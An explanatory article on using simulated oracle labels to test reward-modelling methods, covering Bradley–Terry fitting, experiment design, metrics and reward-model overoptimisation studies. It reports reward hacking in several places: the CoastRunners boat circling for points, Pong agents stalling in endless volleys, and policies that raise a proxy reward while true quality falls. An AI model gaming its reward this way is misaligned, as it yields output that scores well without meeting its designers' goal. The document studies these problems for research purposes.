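# Oracle preference labels as a test of reward-modelling methods, and what they leave out of human labelling

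## What oracle labels are and why researchers use them

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. An engineer usually writes the function that produces these rewards, and often gets it wrong. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it earned more reward by driving in circles, on fire, and crashing into other boats. Reward modelling replaces the engineer's formula with a function learned from people's judgements.

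*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on. An agent acts in a game or a physics simulator according to its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The system cuts pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from this behaviour, and a person judges which clip in each pair is better. Supervised learning then fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the judgements so far. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the next clips come from its changed behaviour. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score by hand, so the reward model scores it instead. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

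A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short continuous piece of one. The return of either is the sum of the rewards along it, sometimes with a discount on later steps. A query is one request for a judgement, and the answer is a label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "oracle" for whatever answers the queries, including people. Experimental papers mostly use the word more narrowly, for a program that answers in a person's place using a reward function it already has. Researchers in robotics and control also call such a program a scripted or simulated teacher.

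### From choices to scores

A person who prefers one clip to another has not given either clip a score, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R₁ and R₂ for the returns that the reward model predicts for two segments. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers segment 1 at

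P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

The log-odds of choosing the first segment equal R₁ − R₂. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choice when the segments are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before the agent trains on them.

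Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)],

where μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the label favours segment 1, the reverse if it favours segment 2, and each is one half for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all the labelled pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives segments 1 and 2 returns of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so P, the predicted probability that segment 1 is preferred, is about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the label favours segment 1, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if it favours segment 2. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap equals the difference between the label and P. The gradient is therefore 0.73 in size for the surprising label, which narrows the gap, and 0.27 for the expected label, which widens it. Over many queries, these updates lead to scores that reproduce most of the choices.

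### A program in the person's place

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran their algorithm with judgements from contractors and, separately, with what they call a synthetic oracle. Their tasks were standard benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, which already had reward functions written by their designers. The experimenters hid the reward function from the agent and gave it to the oracle. For each query, the oracle added up the true reward in each of two clips and immediately chose the one with the higher total. In Atari games, where points are rare, both clips quite often scored zero, and the oracle recorded a tie. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work by Aaron Wilson and others, from 2012, that drew synthetic feedback from its own statistical model of the labeller.

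An oracle that always picks the segment with the higher return is more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes people are. If the true returns are 10.0 and 9.9, the oracle chooses the first segment every time, while a labeller who followed the Bradley–Terry model would choose it about 52% of the time. Some experimenters therefore draw the label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a study of how to train language models with fewer human choices, does this. Chat responses have no game score, so its oracle is itself a reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The oracle scores two responses, converts the scores into a probability and samples a choice.

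### Why not simply ask people?

Researchers use oracle labels partly to save time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds over an average query. At 4 seconds each, 1,000 queries take about 67 minutes. Researchers who propose a method have to compare it with others on several tasks, and they must repeat every run with different random seeds because results in reinforcement learning vary greatly between runs. Eight methods on five tasks with ten seeds make 400 runs, which would take about 444 hours to label, or about eleven 40-hour weeks for one person. Fixing a bug or trying a different learning rate would then mean collecting the labels again.

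Those numbers are not inflated, because four seconds a query is closer to a minimum than an average. Muslimani and Taylor tested an add-on for preference-learning methods by running four existing algorithms with and without it on nine simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. All 360 runs used a simulated teacher. For their study with people, they used only one of the algorithms and two tasks, which they picked because an agent could master them with 40 or 48 preferences. Each session still lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Even if one session covered the runs with and without the add-on, the participant spent more than half a minute per preference, including time for instructions, practice and replaying clips.

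Organising human labelling is harder than paying for it. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of about 5,000 labels at $36, based on the US minimum wage. At that rate, the 400,000 labels in the example would cost a little under $3,000. But the experimenter also has to build an interface, keep labellers available whenever the agent produces new clips, and cope with answers that arrive late or vary in quality. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these burdens may explain why so many studies simulate the feedback.

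Researchers cannot collect one set of human labels and reuse it for every online method, because these methods gather labels while the agent is still learning. Each label applies to a particular pair of segments, and the segments depend on the agent's current policy. Two methods that start from the same agent will train it differently after the first batch of labels, so they will then produce different segments. Many methods also select which pairs to have labelled, typically those the reward model is least certain about, so they would select different pairs even from the same segments.

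Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of their method that used only queries from the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. The reward model had learned about the agent's early behaviour and had little information about what the agent did later. In the game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

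Kaufmann and colleagues note that fixed sets of labels are common in fine-tuning language models and in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from stored trajectories. In the example above, one shared set of 1,000 labels per task would cut the work from 444 hours to under six. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used a fixed set for some experiments to isolate the effect of the training loss, since it removes choices such as when to ask for labels and which clips to show. However, such an experiment cannot test how well a method makes those choices, or how well it works when the agent's behaviour changes during training.

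### A known answer and a controlled labeller

Besides being faster to collect than human labels, oracle labels make a method's results easier to check. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, that nobody has access to a real person's reward function. If an agent trained on someone's preferences behaves oddly, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the method failed or the person wanted something odd. With an oracle, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare how much of it the trained agent collects with how much an agent collects when trained on it directly. When they had no such function, Christiano and colleagues could only describe a goal in words, ask people to judge the result and publish videos.

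The known answer also helps researchers locate a fault. An agent may do badly because the reward model is wrong or because the agent failed to learn from a good one, and comparing the learned rewards with the true ones separates the two cases. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies groups of labellers in which some are unreliable or hostile. Its synthetic set-up fixes both the true ranking of the trajectories and the type of every labeller, so researchers can check whether a method correctly identifies the hostile labellers, which would be hard to do with a real crowd.

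The hidden reward function is "true" only by stipulation. It is one engineer's attempt to describe the task, and in a few of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, agents trained on human labels scored higher on that function than agents trained on it directly.

Oracle labels also give researchers control over the labeller. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect oracle and alter one thing at a time. One of their simulated teachers differs from the perfect one only in giving the wrong answer to 10% of queries, so if a method's results drop, the errors caused it. Researchers can't isolate a single difference between human labellers in this way, because people get tired, disagree with one another and work at their own pace. One of Christiano and colleagues' learning curves, for a one-legged robot called Hopper, is irregular because a contractor strayed from the usual labelling schedule. When they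 changed six design choices separately to see which mattered, they used oracle labels throughout.

### Form, sparsity and noise

An oracle is useful because researchers can control it, but that control also makes it unlike a person. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) names three differences between its oracle's labels and those a person would realistically give.

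- **Form** is the kind of answer. Their oracle reported the return of each trajectory as a number, which is highly informative and easy to learn from. People find it easier to say which of two clips is better, or to call a clip good, bad or neutral. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information.
- **Sparsity** is the share of the data that has labels at all. An oracle can label everything. Human labels cost time and money, so most of the data goes without.
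- **Noise** is the error that comes from a person's uncertainty, where a perfect oracle has none.

An experiment can be realistic on one of these counts and not on another. Christiano and colleagues' oracle gave comparisons, a form of answer humans can give, and only 350 to 1,400 of them on the robot tasks, but it never made a mistake. Early and colleagues labelled several thousand trajectories per task with exact returns, then added noise in a separate test. They chose noise because it was an established way to make oracle experiments more realistic. They left form and sparsity to future work, to be followed by trials with human labels. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper's statement that it used an oracle unless it also reports what kind of answers the oracle gave, how many, and how often they were wrong.

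The list assumes that the person and the oracle judge by the same standard. If a person judges a robot by how gracefully it walks, but the reward function counts only its speed, the person is giving good labels for a different goal rather than noisy labels for the same one.

### How often researchers check with people

Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. "About half" is safer, because they list 22 studies that did and 23 that did not, and one paper, by Katherine Metcalf and colleagues in 2023, appears in both groups. They found the studies through web searches and citations of two well-known works, and they excluded purely theoretical papers, papers that had appeared only as preprints, and everything on large language models. The figure therefore applies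 to research on robots, games and similar tasks.

The studies that did involve people were often limited. The listed numbers of participants range from 4 to 143, and four studies gave no number. Only 41% of these studies included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. Kharyal and colleagues call the shortage of human testing alarming because a method developed only on simulated feedback may fail on inconsistent and biased feedback from real people. The list covers only the tests in each paper, though, so it leaves out later human tests of the same methods. For example, PEBBLE, a preference-learning method from 2021, had no such test in its own paper, but Muslimani and Taylor later tested it with preferences from the 16 participants in their study.

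## Setting up an oracle experiment with a known reward function

In an oracle experiment, the researcher chooses a task with a known reward function, hides that function from the learner, generates trajectories, has the oracle label them, fits a reward model to the labels, trains a policy on the reward model, and scores the policy with the hidden function. Choices at every step can make a method look better than it is, usually unintentionally.

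### Choosing a task in which the reward matters

A task can test a reward-modelling method only if an agent does badly on it without the right reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether this was true of 17 standard datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained a policy as usual. On one dataset for the one-legged robot Hopper, the policy trained on the true rewards had a return of 1,152, and the one trained on a constant reward had a return of 1,193. But in a maze task, the constant reward reduced the score from 134.6 to 30.5.

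Many offline algorithms partly imitate the behaviour in their data. If that behaviour is good, the policy will be good whatever the reward model has learned. Shin and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks where a random policy and policies trained with zero or average reward all did much worse than one trained with the true reward, which left five of the 17 tasks. Online experiments have a similar problem when the length of an episode depends on success. If an episode ends when the robot falls, it can learn to stay upright from a reward of +1 at every step. Training a separate policy on a constant reward, for comparison with the one trained on the learned reward, takes little extra work and exposes both problems.

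### Hiding the reward from the researcher too

Even when the code hides the reward function from the learner, the researcher still knows it and can let that knowledge influence the design. Early and colleagues, whose experiments are the worked case below, gave their reward models a memory of two numbers because they knew that two would be enough for their tasks. For one task they also built in a bias against negative predictions because they knew that the true rewards were never negative. A researcher modelling a real person's preferences would not know how much memory was enough or whether the true rewards could be negative.

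Design choices in the oracle can help a method in the same way. Kharyal and colleagues used a simulated rater that sorted segments into classes by return, with thresholds set separately for most tasks. On a walking task it used 16 classes for the first 40 ratings, most of them for poor performances, and ten after that. Tuning settings such as the learning rate also leaks information about the hidden reward if the researcher picks whichever value scores best on it. One remedy is to choose these settings on one set of tasks and report results on another.

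### Generating and labelling trajectories

Trajectories can come from random actions, from previously trained agents or, in online methods, from the learner itself. For their offline tests, Kharyal and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, stored its trajectories during training, and sampled equally from each rating class, which gave the reward model an even spread of examples from failure to success. Their human participants' ratings were less even, and some participants put only one trajectory in a class.

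Selecting the data can also leave gaps in it. In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key. They limited how many trajectories of each kind entered the dataset, but had no category for agents that reached the treasure without the key, so the dataset probably contained few long examples of this. When they later tested such a trajectory, the best reward model predicted no reward at first, but began to predict reward after the agent had waited in the zone for a while, as if the agent had the key.

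The researcher chooses the form, sparsity and noise of the oracle's labels. More informative, more plentiful or less noisy labels make the rest of the experiment easier.

### Fitting the reward model and training the policy

The researcher should hold back some labelled trajectories and choose between reward models by how well they predict those labels, rather than by their error on the hidden per-step rewards, which no labeller provides. The learning algorithm and the amount of policy training should then be the same for every reward, with several random seeds for each. One set of runs should use the true reward for comparison.

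Rival methods also need settings that suit them. Kharyal and colleagues tried their own schedule for requesting feedback on rival methods and found that it did not help and sometimes hurt, so they reported those methods with their usual schedules. Using the same schedule for every method would have favoured their own.

### Measuring the result

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) describes assessing a learned reward without a known true one as a fuzzy, many-sided judgement. An oracle experiment allows exact measures, but a bad reward model can still score well on any one of them.

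Error in predicted return is the squared difference between the predicted and true return of a trajectory, averaged over trajectories that the model has not seen. It does not depend on which steps the model rewards. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then open a chest, and only opening the chest earns anything:

| | Walk | Pick up key | Walk | Open chest | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
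| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If every trajectory in the data contains both events or neither, the learned reward predicts every return perfectly. But an agent trained on it will pick up the key and have no reason to go on to the chest, so its true return is zero. The labels can't reveal this error, because a score for a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps earned it. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm handles this by initially assuming that every step contributed equally.

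Mean squared error in per-step reward does detect the fault, since in the example it is (0 + 100 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50. Calculating it requires the true reward at every step, which only an oracle experiment can supply. It also counts harmless differences as errors. Doubling all the rewards, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged but may produce a large error. A small error can also matter a great deal. If a model gives 0.1 too much reward in one corner of a room, the squared error there is only 0.01, but an agent that stays in the corner for 100 steps collects 10 unearned points.

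Normalised return measures how well the policy performs by dividing the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward by that of the policy trained on the true reward. This ratio is misleading when returns are negative, since a policy scoring −40 against −20 would get a 2 even though it is worse. Shin and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the return of a random policy from both numbers before dividing, then multiplying the ratio by 100, so that a random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

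On the Hopper dataset mentioned above, the constant reward works out at about 104 on this scale, while rewards learned from oracle comparisons scored between 89 and 94. Those high scores therefore don't show that the rewards were learned well. The ratio is also unstable when the true reward leads to a poor policy. In a robot-kitchen task, one learned reward scored 159, but the policy trained on the true reward had a raw score of only 0.3. Both figures were averages over three seeds.

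Task success can replace the return as a measure of whether the agent achieved its goal. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to tune a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game where a spacecraft must land between two flags. They counted how often the trained lander touched down with at least one leg on the pad. For each reward function, they trained agents with five seeds, took five versions of each agent from late in training and ran each version five times, giving 125 attempts. A success rate is easy to interpret, and an agent gets no credit for exploiting a minor term in the reward function. However, it does not measure how the agent landed, and on a hard task every method may score zero.

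### Agreement in ranking

The return of a trained policy depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, and it takes a full training run to find out. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares how a person and a reward function rank the same trajectories. In an oracle experiment, the ground-truth reward takes the person's place. The formula is

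TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order, Q the number they rank in opposite orders, X the number tied only under the reward function, and Y the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car with four options: drive safely, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. A reward function gives safe driving a return of 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, so the gamble has an expected return of 4 and ranks above parking. A person would probably rather stay parked than gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

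The labels depend only on the order of the returns, so multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change them. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that scores states and γ is the discount factor. Over an endless trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so shaping doesn't change the order of trajectories with the same start. In a short segment, a term for the last state also remains, so the order can change.

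The coefficient can mislead if the trajectories all come from one kind of behaviour, because a reward function that fails elsewhere can still score 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend mixing trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that, in that racing game, the coefficient reliably predicted which reward functions would produce preferred agents only above a certain number of preferences. It adds that its main experiments, which used at most 40, were unlikely to have benefited much from the coefficient. An oracle can supply thousands of pairs, so this limit matters mainly when people do the ranking.

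Even with plenty of pairs, a good ranking does not guarantee a good policy. Kharyal and colleagues compared their rating-based method, R4, with another rating-based method, RbRL, and three that learn from comparisons. These are their results for a simulated running robot called Cheetah:

| Method | Ranking agreement (TAC) | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.88 | 464 |
| SURF | 0.84 | 496 |
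| QPA | 0.81 | 502 |
| R4 | 0.60 | 748 |
| RbRL | 0.02 | 111 |

Among the first four methods, the order by ranking agreement is the reverse of the order by return. On a walking task, however, the two measures put all five methods in the same order. The measures probably disagree in the first case because the coefficient gives every pair equal weight, including pairs of mediocre runs, while training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. Researchers should be especially careful with the coefficient when a method trains on it directly, as one by Muslimani, Du and colleagues does.

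### A worked case: rewards that depend on the past

Most reward models score each step from the current state and action alone. People watch a clip from start to finish, so what they saw earlier may affect how they judge what comes later. Early and colleagues tested whether a reward model with memory could learn such judgements. Their oracle's reward at each step depended on the state, the action and a hidden variable that summarised the past.

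Four of their five tasks take place on a square map. The agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still, for 100 steps, and both the agent and the reward model observe only its position. Each task has a treasure zone, with a different rule for what it pays:

- In Timer, the zone costs the agent 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 point per step after that.
- In Moving, it pays 1 point per step but slides from side to side.
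- In Key, it pays 1 point per step, but only after the agent has visited a second zone to collect a key.
- In Charger, it pays an amount that depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to 1 point per step after 50 steps of charging.

The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander with episodes of up to 500 steps. The craft has to land, spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover in a zone above it. The craft's position and speed don't show whether it has already landed.

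For the map tasks, Early and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000 per task, using the quotas described above to get a wide range of outcomes. Random actions would almost never land a spacecraft, so for Lunar Lander they took 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the oracle's reward. They concede that training agents before learning a reward model may seem backwards. The oracle labelled each trajectory with its exact return, and the reward models were trained to minimise the squared error in predicted return.

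The baseline was a memoryless network that scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three models used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. The Embedding LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its final memory. Its reward for a single step is the return predicted just after that step minus the return predicted just before it. The Instance LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds up the rewards, so training acts on them directly. The last model adds a skip connection, which passes the current state and action directly to the part that predicts the reward, so the memory only has to represent the past.

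Each cell below gives the mean squared error in return, then in per-step reward. Lower is better.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.24 / 0.068 | 7.764 / 0.011 | 7.783 / 0.025 | 2.297 / 7.484 |
| Embedding LSTM | 3.151 / 101.8 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.416 / 120.2 |
| Instance LSTM | 7.313 / 0.263 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 1.223 / 9.336 |
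| Instance LSTM with skip connection | 0.605 / 0.073 | 5.307 / 0.026 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.125 / 0.001 | 0.501 / 7.365 |

*Rewards divided by 100; per-step errors in units of 0.00001.

The Embedding LSTM's results on Timer, a real task, illustrate the same point as the key and chest example. Its error in return is about 40 times smaller than the memoryless network's, but its error in per-step reward is nearly 500 times larger. True rewards in Timer are always between −1 and 1, yet the model's step rewards are typically off by about 10. Each step reward is the difference between successive predictions, so the sum depends only on the final prediction. Training corrected only that final prediction, so the earlier ones could be almost anything.

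The memoryless network has the opposite problem. In Moving, its per-step error is almost the same as the Instance LSTM's, but its error in return is twice as large. Its per-step errors must tend to have the same sign within a trajectory, so they add up.

The Lunar Lander figures cover only the best five of the ten models of each kind that Early and colleagues trained. They chose these by per-step reward error, because many of the others had got stuck early in training. They needed the hidden reward to make that selection, but could probably have found most of the stuck models without it, since these had a high error in predicted return, which can be calculated from the labels alone.

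### Policies that beat the oracle's own reward

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the three LSTM models and scored the agents with the oracle. Each agent received the reward model's memory along with the state, because the state alone did not include information such as whether the agent had the key. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward, some with the true hidden variable and some without. The agents without the hidden variable did poorly.

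The skip-connection model produced the best policies of the three. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on the other two models almost never learned to hover, which was half the task. One of those two, the Embedding LSTM, had the lowest error in predicted return on Lunar Lander, so a researcher who used only that measure would have chosen it over the model that produced better policies.

In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained on the skip-connection model outperformed those trained on the true reward with the true hidden variable. This is possible because a reward function can define the goal perfectly and still be hard to learn from. The researchers found three useful differences between their best Lunar Lander model and the oracle. The oracle gave the same hovering reward everywhere in the hover zone, while the model gave more in the upper half, where a craft is less likely to drop out of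 the zone by accident. The model also gave slightly negative rewards near the edges of the map, where leaving the screen ends the episode. Finally, it gave some reward along the way from the pad up to the hover zone, which may have guided agents there.

For Timer, Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for agents to use than the true hidden variable, a step counter running to 100. The agent received this counter alongside coordinates between 0 and 1. An LSTM's memory stays between −1 and 1, and in this model it also changed quickly around step 50, when the treasure zone starts to give reward. An agent would plausibly find the switch more easily from this memory than from a raw count, but no experiment separated the effect of the smaller range from that of the quick change. Rescaling the counter for the comparison agents would have been a simple test.

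A normalised return above 1 may therefore mean that the comparison agents had a reward or an input that was harder to learn from, so it doesn't show that the reward model represents the task more accurately than the oracle.

### Swapping the labels

To imitate uncertain human labellers, Early and colleagues swapped return labels among a share of the trajectories, so the set of labels stayed the same but some were attached to the wrong trajectories. They raised the share from zero to a half, with three repeats, on the four map tasks. They left out Lunar Lander because of its long training times.

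The reward models' errors grew fairly slowly as the share of swapped labels rose. The test measured error in return and in per-step reward on each task, eight measures in all. On seven of them, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless network with no swaps. The exception was per-step reward in Timer, where positive and negative rewards mix. The memoryless network is an easy baseline to beat, because it cannot represent these tasks at all. The test also measured only the reward models' errors, so it doesn't show how well agents trained on those models would have done.

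There is a mathematical reason to expect slow decay. A swapped label has nothing to do with the trajectory it lands on, so its expected value is simply the average return. If a share p of the labels is swapped, the expected label for a trajectory with true return G is

(1 − p) × G + p × (average return).

With p = 0.3, a model trained on unlimited data would learn returns that are closer to the average than the true returns but still in the right order. The best policy would also stay the same, because every episode on the map has the same length. With 5,000 trajectories, some random error remains.

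The result is reassuring about mistakes unrelated to a clip's content, such as occasionally entering a score for the wrong clip. The test is harsher than human labelling in one respect, because a swap can give the worst trajectory the best one's score, which an attentive person would rarely do. Other ways of simulating errors make mistakes more likely when two options are close. But the result does not extend to errors that depend on content. If a labeller judges each clip mainly by its ending, the expected label no longer follows the true return, and more data will only make the model reproduce the labeller's habit more precisely. Early and colleagues hoped that a memory would let reward models capture such habits, but in their five tasks the memory only had to track facts about the world, such as the time or a key. The labels that were not swapped were also exact returns, which no person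 could supply by watching a clip.

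## Using a large reward model as the oracle for language models

In games and robot simulations, an oracle can use the reward function that the task's designers wrote. For text, a program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an explanation is or how good a short story is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced what has become the standard oracle method for language models. They froze an existing large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses in place of a person, and smaller proxy reward models learn from the labels. The experimenter then optimises a language model against one of the proxies and tracks the gold score of its responses, which plays no part in the optimisation.

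Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimisation. A policy trained on an imperfect proxy usually improves at first, but after a certain point its proxy score keeps rising while its responses get worse. Finding that point requires a separate measure of quality, which a gold model provides cheaply for any text.

### The original experiment

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and came from InstructGPT, a project in which OpenAI used human preferences to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results. They trained proxies with between 3 million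 and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels and used the other 10,000 to check them.

Gao and colleagues optimised responses against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed. It generates n responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to change the policy gradually. Both methods shift the responses away from what the starting policy would typically have written. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this shift as the average, over the new responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its probability under the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated it from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

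With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The gold reward is zero for the starting policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Fitting the curve to the data gives the constants a and b, which differ between the two kinds of optimisation. Roughly, a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses.

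The first curve is a parabola with slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
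| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Going from 147 samples to 22,000 would take 150 times as much computation and lose a quarter of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the good fit over that range confirmed a prediction.

One of their prompts was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 responses, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score of its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

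Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score, and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

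Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all of them, while b fell steadily with size. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest change in b moves the peak considerably. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for its KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping earlier. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it.

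The exact shape of the curves is less certain than their rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They replaced the gold score with the win rate of the policy's summaries in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error.

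### Why people could hardly have supplied the labels

Gao and colleagues give cost as their reason for using a gold model, and a rough calculation supports them. Near 50%, a win rate measured from N comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√N, so reducing the error to one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. Measuring ten points on the curve for each of eight proxy sizes would take 200,000 comparisons, on top of the 100,000 training labels. If reading and comparing two responses takes a minute, all 300,000 comparisons would take 5,000 hours, or 125 forty-hour weeks.

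A gold model can also score all 60,000 responses to a prompt, which lets the experimenter calculate the expected result for every smaller n from the same sample. A person taking 30 seconds per response would need 500 hours to score them all.

### Three studies from 2026

Recent studies use the same arrangement with newer models to answer different questions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a policy can gain from a given number of labels. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two kinds of proxy for training models to write stories. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the Google DeepMind study whose oracle samples its choices, tested ways to select responses for labelling.

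| Study | Gold model | Learners | Number of labels | How the labels were drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B GPT-3 reward model | 3M–3B GPT-3 proxies | 100,000 | Higher score wins |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 proxies | 600 to 300,000 | Higher score wins; in other runs, sampled with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B Qwen3 judge | 0.6B–14B Qwen3 proxies | About 21,800 | A verdict for each order of the pair; contradictory verdicts dropped |
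| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9B Gemma reward models and policies | Up to 200,000 | Sampled with Bradley–Terry probabilities |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 responses to each and paired them. They trained proxies on larger and larger parts of this set, then ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each number of labels M, they recorded the highest gold reward across all values of n. This peak grew linearly with √log M, which increases very slowly. A 500-fold increase in labels, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

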